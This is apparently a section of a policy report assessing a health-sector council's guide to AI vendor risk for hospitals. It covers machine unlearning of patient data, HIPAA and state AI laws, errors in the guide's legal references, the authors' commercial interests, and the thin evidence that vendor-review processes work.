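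The most reliable way to remove a hospital's records from a model is to retrain it without them. Bourtoule and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning* (2021), reduced the computing this takes by dividing the training data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that deleting a record requires retraining only one of them. But a vendor has to set this up before it first trains the tool.

Faster methods adjust the finished model so that it appears to have forgotten. Zhang and colleagues tested several in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). With methods meant to preserve a model's general abilities, models still kept 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average. When the researchers stored the weights less precisely, a common way to make models cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. The tests used books and news articles, so the percentages may differ for patient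 records. Even so, a hospital shouldn't accept a vendor's assurance that a model has "unlearned" its data just because the model no longer answers a few questions.

Retiring a model doesn't solve the problem either, because the model may still exist. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term and hopes to make past models available again.

The hospital should therefore ask for a more detailed certificate than the standard requires. The certificate should list each model version that anyone trained on the hospital's data, what happened to that version, the date the last backup expires, and the suppliers that have confirmed their own deletions. If the contract banned training from the start, the certificate should list no models, and the vendor can sign a statement that none were trained on the hospital's data.

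## Legal standing, reception and evidence of effect

The Health Sector Coordinating Council states in its disclaimer that hospitals aren't legally required to follow the guide, and that following all seven phases doesn't guarantee compliance with the law. It also tells readers to consult a lawyer licensed in their state before acting on any legal matter. A voluntary document can still have legal consequences once vendors, insurers or courts start to use it.

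### How a voluntary guide can gain force

The guide can become legally binding most directly through a contract. If a vendor signs a contract containing the council's sample clause on training data, that clause binds the vendor like any other term. A hospital should copy specific clauses rather than require the vendor to "follow the guide". The guide has three conflicting rules on the timing of security patches, for example, and each side could cite the one it preferred.

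The guide can also have an effect through insurance. Insurers often ask applicants about their security, and a hospital that follows the guide will have more to report, but its answers have to be true. In 2015 the insurer Columbia Casualty sued Cottage Health, a California hospital group, to recover about $4.1 million it had paid to settle claims over a data breach. It argued that Cottage had not kept up the practices described in its application, which included checks on outside companies. The court dismissed that first suit without deciding who was right, because the parties had to try mediation before suing. A hospital that has only adopted the council's model policy should not tell an insurer that it follows the whole guide.

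The guide could also be cited in a negligence suit. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court let a jury consider accreditation standards and the hospital's own bylaws as evidence of the care it owed, though not as conclusive proof. Suppose an ambient scribe's error injures a patient at a hospital that never tested the scribe on its own consultations. The patient's lawyer could point out that an industry council recommended such tests. The hospital could answer that few others run them, but this is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although most tug owners did not supply them.

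In a lawsuit, a hospital's own policy may be more damaging than the guide. If the hospital has copied the guide's rule that clinicians must check every AI-assisted record, but its logs show doctors signing drafts within seconds, a patient's lawyer can use that rule against the hospital. Hospitals should therefore adopt only the rules they intend to enforce.

### Could the guide reduce a HIPAA penalty?

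U.S. Congress' *H.R. 7898* (2020), signed into law on 5 January 2021, gives hospitals and their business associates a reason to adopt certain voluntary practices. If an organisation can show that it has had "recognized security practices" in place for at least the previous 12 months, HHS must take this into account when it sets fines, conducts audits or negotiates remedies under HIPAA's Security Rule. HHS may not increase a fine because an organisation lacks such practices.

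The guide does not clearly fit any of the three kinds of practice the law recognises. The first kind comes from a section of the NIST Act that covers NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, but the guide relies more on the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST wrote under a different provision.

The second comes from section 405(d) of the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, under which HHS and the council's working group jointly produced *Health Industry Cybersecurity Practices*. The American Hospital Association (AHA) belongs to the working group, as it noted when the 2021 law passed (AHA, 2021). The council adapted some of the practices for its guide but published the guide in its own name, not as a 405(d) document.

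The third covers other cybersecurity programmes "developed, recognized, or promulgated through regulations under other statutory authorities". A hospital would have only a weak argument that HHS has recognised the guide in this way, because the department's emergency preparedness office recommended it in an October blog post, not in a regulation.

The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR), which enforces HIPAA, explained its view of recognized security practices in an October 2022 video. *Office of Civil Rights Guidance on Recognized Security Practices* (Ferguson, 2022) reports that OCR knew of only two qualifying standards, the NIST Cybersecurity Framework and the 405(d) practices. OCR promised more guidance if an organisation established another. The guide therefore probably doesn't qualify on its own.

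The guide can still help a hospital document a programme that does qualify. OCR wants evidence that an organisation carried out its practices, such as dated policies, meeting minutes, training materials, screenshots and vendor contracts. It also stresses an accurate inventory of hardware and software. Several phases of the council's process produce such records. But OCR expects the practices throughout the organisation, so careful records on three AI tools would not make up for leaving hundreds of computers out of the inventory.

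A hospital that started on the day the council published the guide would not have the required 12 months of records until 15 April 2027. Even then, Ferguson explains, the practices may reduce a penalty but are not a safe harbor, which would guarantee protection. They also concern only the Security Rule, so they wouldn't help a hospital whose scribe recorded the wrong dose.

Congress may strengthen this incentive. On 7 October, Greig (2026) reported in *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill* that the Senate had unanimously passed a bill requiring minimum protections such as multi-factor authentication. According to Crowell & Moring's *Senate Advances Bipartisan Health Care Cybersecurity Reform*, the bill would also create a formal safe harbor that could reduce penalties for organisations with recognised practices. The law firm described an earlier version, so hospitals should check the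 final text if the bill becomes law.

### The guide beside the binding rules

The council asks for considerably more than HIPAA's Security Rule requires. The rule requires a hospital to analyse the risks to its electronic PHI, but not to test a vendor's model or monitor the vendor day to day.

HHS proposed a much stricter Security Rule in January 2025. Each year, hospitals would get written verification from their business associates that the required technical safeguards were in place. Business associates would have 24 hours to tell a hospital after activating an emergency plan. Clark Hill reports that the proposal would also require a full inventory of technology and end the distinction between "required" and "addressable" measures. Organisations can currently replace or skip an addressable measure if they document why it is not reasonable.

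It is too early for hospitals to plan around the proposed changes to the HIPAA Security Rule. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that HHS, which had projected a final rule for May 2026, has reclassified the proposal as a long-term action. Troutman (2026) describes "widespread backlash and critique", and Clark Hill suggests that HHS may be considering a narrower version.

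The table compares the guide with the main rules and with one other voluntary document.

| Rule or guidance | What it asks of a hospital | Where the council asks for more | Where it asks for less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule | Analyse risks to all electronic PHI and sign BAAs | Evidence about the model, and checks after updates | The guide leaves out AI that the hospital builds itself |
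| Federal nondiscrimination rule | Make reasonable efforts to find and reduce bias in tools that support care decisions | Regular tracking of results by patient group | The form requires a bias assessment only for High and Critical tools |
| FDA device rules | Report deaths and serious injuries; most other duties fall on the manufacturer | Local tests of the device and its updates | The guide gives no reporting deadlines |
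| State AI laws | Varies; often disclosure or human review | Human oversight of every AI tool | Phase 3 leaves disclosure partly to the hospital's risk tolerance |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance (voluntary) | Set up governance, monitor tools and report safety events | Contract wording and detailed vendor questions | The guide has no system for sharing safety reports between hospitals |

The second row shows the most serious gap. Since May 2025, the nondiscrimination rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act has required these efforts from organisations that receive federal health funding, including nearly all hospitals. The council's list of laws for vendors omits this rule, and the council's form makes an exception for Medium tools that the rule does not. The hospital should ask which tools in any tier use race, sex, age or disability as inputs.

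State laws also limit choices that the council leaves open. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, providers must tell patients when they use AI in their care, though they have more time to do so in emergencies. California requires a notice on messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. Another California law prevents health insurers from letting AI alone deny care as medically unnecessary. Illinois requires therapists to get written consent before using AI to record or transcribe a session.

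The council's advice on disclosure is inconsistent. The model policy requires disclosure whenever AI is used, but Phase 3 does not. A hospital in Texas that relied on Phase 3 and decided its sepsis alert was too minor to mention could break the law. The model policy is safer to copy, though the hospital still has to check its state's rules on timing and wording.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and CHAI published guidance on responsible AI in September 2025. Its seven elements are governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. The guidance was voluntary when it came out, and the Joint Commission planned a voluntary certification to go with it. Hospitals could therefore ignore the guidance without risking their accreditation, although an accreditor can later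 turn such guidance into a standard.

The two documents work well together because the Joint Commission's guidance gives a board a short list of what to set up, while the council supplies forms and contract language. The confidential reporting is a useful addition for faults that affect many hospitals at once. When the council announced its governance guide, it said the guide covers clinical safety and ethics only where they overlap with cybersecurity, and that organisations need a broader programme for the rest.

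### Checking the legal references

Several of the guide's references were already out of date in April 2026, and a few are misleading.

| Reference in the guide | Problem | What a hospital should use |
|---|---|---|
| PATCH Act of 2022, listed among the laws vendors must follow | Congress never passed this bill under that name | Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act |
| FDA's Quality System Regulation, 21 CFR 820 | The FDA replaced it with a revised rule on 2 February 2026 | The Quality Management System Regulation, in the same part of the code |
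| 2023 draft guidance on planned changes to AI devices | Two versions old | The August 2025 version |
| 2023 guidance on device cybersecurity | The FDA replaced it in June 2025 | The current version, which covers section 524B |
| 2019 discussion paper on changes to AI devices | It was only a proposal | The current law and guidance on planned changes |
| FDA guidance on computer software assurance | It covers software that manufacturers use to make devices or manage quality | Useful as an analogy only |

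The guide's clearest mistake concerns the PATCH Act. In December 2022, Congress included several of the bill's main ideas in a spending law that created section 524B. Makers of internet-connected devices must now give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws, along with a software bill of materials. These duties apply to devices submitted to the FDA since 29 March 2023, so an older infusion pump may have neither. Because manufacturers submit the software bill of materials only to the FDA, a hospital still has to request a copy.

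If a hospital copied the council's list into a contract, the vendor would be promising to comply with the PATCH Act, a bill with no legal force. This would probably do little harm, since most contracts also require the vendor to follow all applicable laws. But a hospital that asked a device maker for proof of "PATCH Act compliance" could get a confident assurance that didn't show the device met any legal requirement.

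The change to the quality rule matters mainly to manufacturers. The new version incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management in medical device manufacturing. The council mentions that standard in a vendor question, but its model policy, published ten weeks after the change, uses the rule's old name. The list of laws also includes the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which covers federal agencies and those who run systems for them, so it rarely applies to a private hospital's AI scribe.

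These errors suggest that the guide needed another round of editing. The guide also prints most of the first appendix twice and skips number 5 in the reference list. The errors don't make the testing advice worse, but a lawyer should check every citation before a hospital adopts the policy or the contract language.

### Who has welcomed the guide

The best-known outside endorsement, from the AHA, is not fully independent because the AHA is a member of the group that wrote the guide. Its notice of the guide's release carried a quotation praising the "practical, step-by-step guidance" (AHA, 2026). HHS also recommended the guide, but it is the council's federal partner. Both know the sector well, and hospitals may take their approval seriously, but neither reported that the process had worked anywhere.

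Most of the other attention came from the trade press. The HIPAA Journal, TechTarget's *New HSCC guidance tackles third-party AI risk* and Healthcare Innovation's *New Comprehensive AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide for Healthcare* summarised the contents. TechInformed compared the guide with the council's November 2025 preview. HealthExec also covered it, in *Healthcare cybersecurity has never been so complicated—or so plannable*. This coverage publicises the guide to hospitals, but it is not evidence that anyone uses it.

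Public reports of hospitals, insurers or vendors adopting the guide are hard to find, as are detailed critiques. The most likely early users are the authors' employers, which include McLaren Health, Essentia Health, Stanford Children's Health and the insurer CareFirst. But an employee's work on the guide doesn't commit the employer to follow it. Hospitals may also use parts of the guide without announcing it, since organisations rarely publicise their vendor questionnaires.

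### The authors' expertise and interests

Ed Gaudet and Samantha Jacques led the task group. Gaudet founded and runs Censinet, which sells software that health care organisations use to send questionnaires to vendors, score the answers and track risks. Jacques works for McLaren, a Michigan hospital group that suffered ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024.

Gaudet's company, Censinet, could also profit from the guide, because a hospital that uses the council's long questionnaire has more reason to buy software to manage it. The council recommends "scalable due diligence tools" and asks hospitals to consider platforms for monitoring AI. Censinet has promoted the guide on its website, saying it has "the weight to shape how teams review AI vendors in 2026". The company lists AI bills of materials and model cards among the tools the guide adds, although the guide has no template for either.

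This doesn't show that commercial interest distorted the advice. The guide is free, doesn't recommend Censinet's products, and starts by asking whether a hospital needs AI at all. The council's members also had to approve it. Of the eighteen primary authors, five work for makers of devices or laboratory equipment, four for companies that sell security, compliance or AI governance services, four for hospitals or health systems, and two for insurers. The device makers have to answer such questionnaires, so they have a reason to keep them short.

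None of the authors works for a leading developer of language models, a large records vendor or an AI scribe company. This may help explain why the sample contract requires customer approval for updates that a cloud vendor installs for all customers at once. The author list also includes no patient organisation. The council names each author's employer but includes no statement of financial interests.

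A hospital can guard against the commercial interest by trying the process before buying new software. A spreadsheet is enough for ten well-chosen questions. If staff later struggle to track 200 vendors, they will know which software features they need.

### Does this kind of process work?

No published study appears to have tested the guide. Research on similar methods provides some weak evidence, but most of it predates today's AI and does not measure harm to patients.

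The most relevant study of hospitals is *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), by Corey Angst and colleagues, which used data on more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. It found that buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. Investments were less effective at hospitals that adopted security mainly for appearances than at those that built it into their work. The researchers used traits such as size and age to infer statistically which group each hospital belonged to, and did not observe what staff did. The study did not cover vendor reviews.

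A hospital can put its name in the blanks of the guide's model policy in an afternoon, but the policy will probably do little for patients if nobody then has time to compare drafts with recordings.

The evidence for questionnaires is weaker. In 2020, RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute surveyed about 150 people who manage vendor risk. Most of them used questionnaires, but only 14% of respondents were highly confident that their vendors met security requirements. RiskRecon had an interest in this result because it sells security ratings, which compete with questionnaires. The survey also measured confidence rather than breaches.

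There is better evidence for security ratings, which use signs visible from the internet. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Yang Liu and colleagues trained a model on 258 such signs, including misconfigured servers, and tested it against incidents from 2013 and 2014. The model identified 90% of the organisations that had an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of the others.

Those figures are less impressive when breaches are rare. Suppose a hospital group has 1,000 vendors and 20 of them will suffer a breach next year. The model would correctly flag 18 vendors and wrongly flag 98, so only 16% of its warnings would be right. That could help the group decide which vendors to question first, but would be a poor reason to cancel the contracts of all 116 flagged vendors. The signs also don't show whether an AI scribe transcribes doses incorrectly.

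Research on AI governance has mostly measured activities rather than outcomes. The national survey data, for example, show how many hospitals evaluate their predictive models, but not whether patients at those hospitals suffer fewer errors. Hospitals with active committees also tend to have more money and staff, so a simple comparison could mistake the effect of those resources for the effect of the committee.

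A trial that counted breaches would be impractical. Suppose 5% of hospitals have a serious vendor breach each year and the guide could reduce that to 4%. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, a one-year trial would need:

n = 7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 6,740 hospitals in each group

The United States has only about 6,100 hospitals in total.

A smaller experiment could test whether the guide helps reviewers find problems. Researchers could write a file about an invented scribe vendor and plant ten weaknesses in it, such as a missing BAA with the model developer or a bias test on only 40 patients. Half the review teams would use the guide and half their normal process. If teams using the guide found two more weaknesses on average, and results typically varied by about two between teams, about 17 teams in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The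 researchers should also record each team's hours, because small hospitals need to know how much extra time the guide takes.
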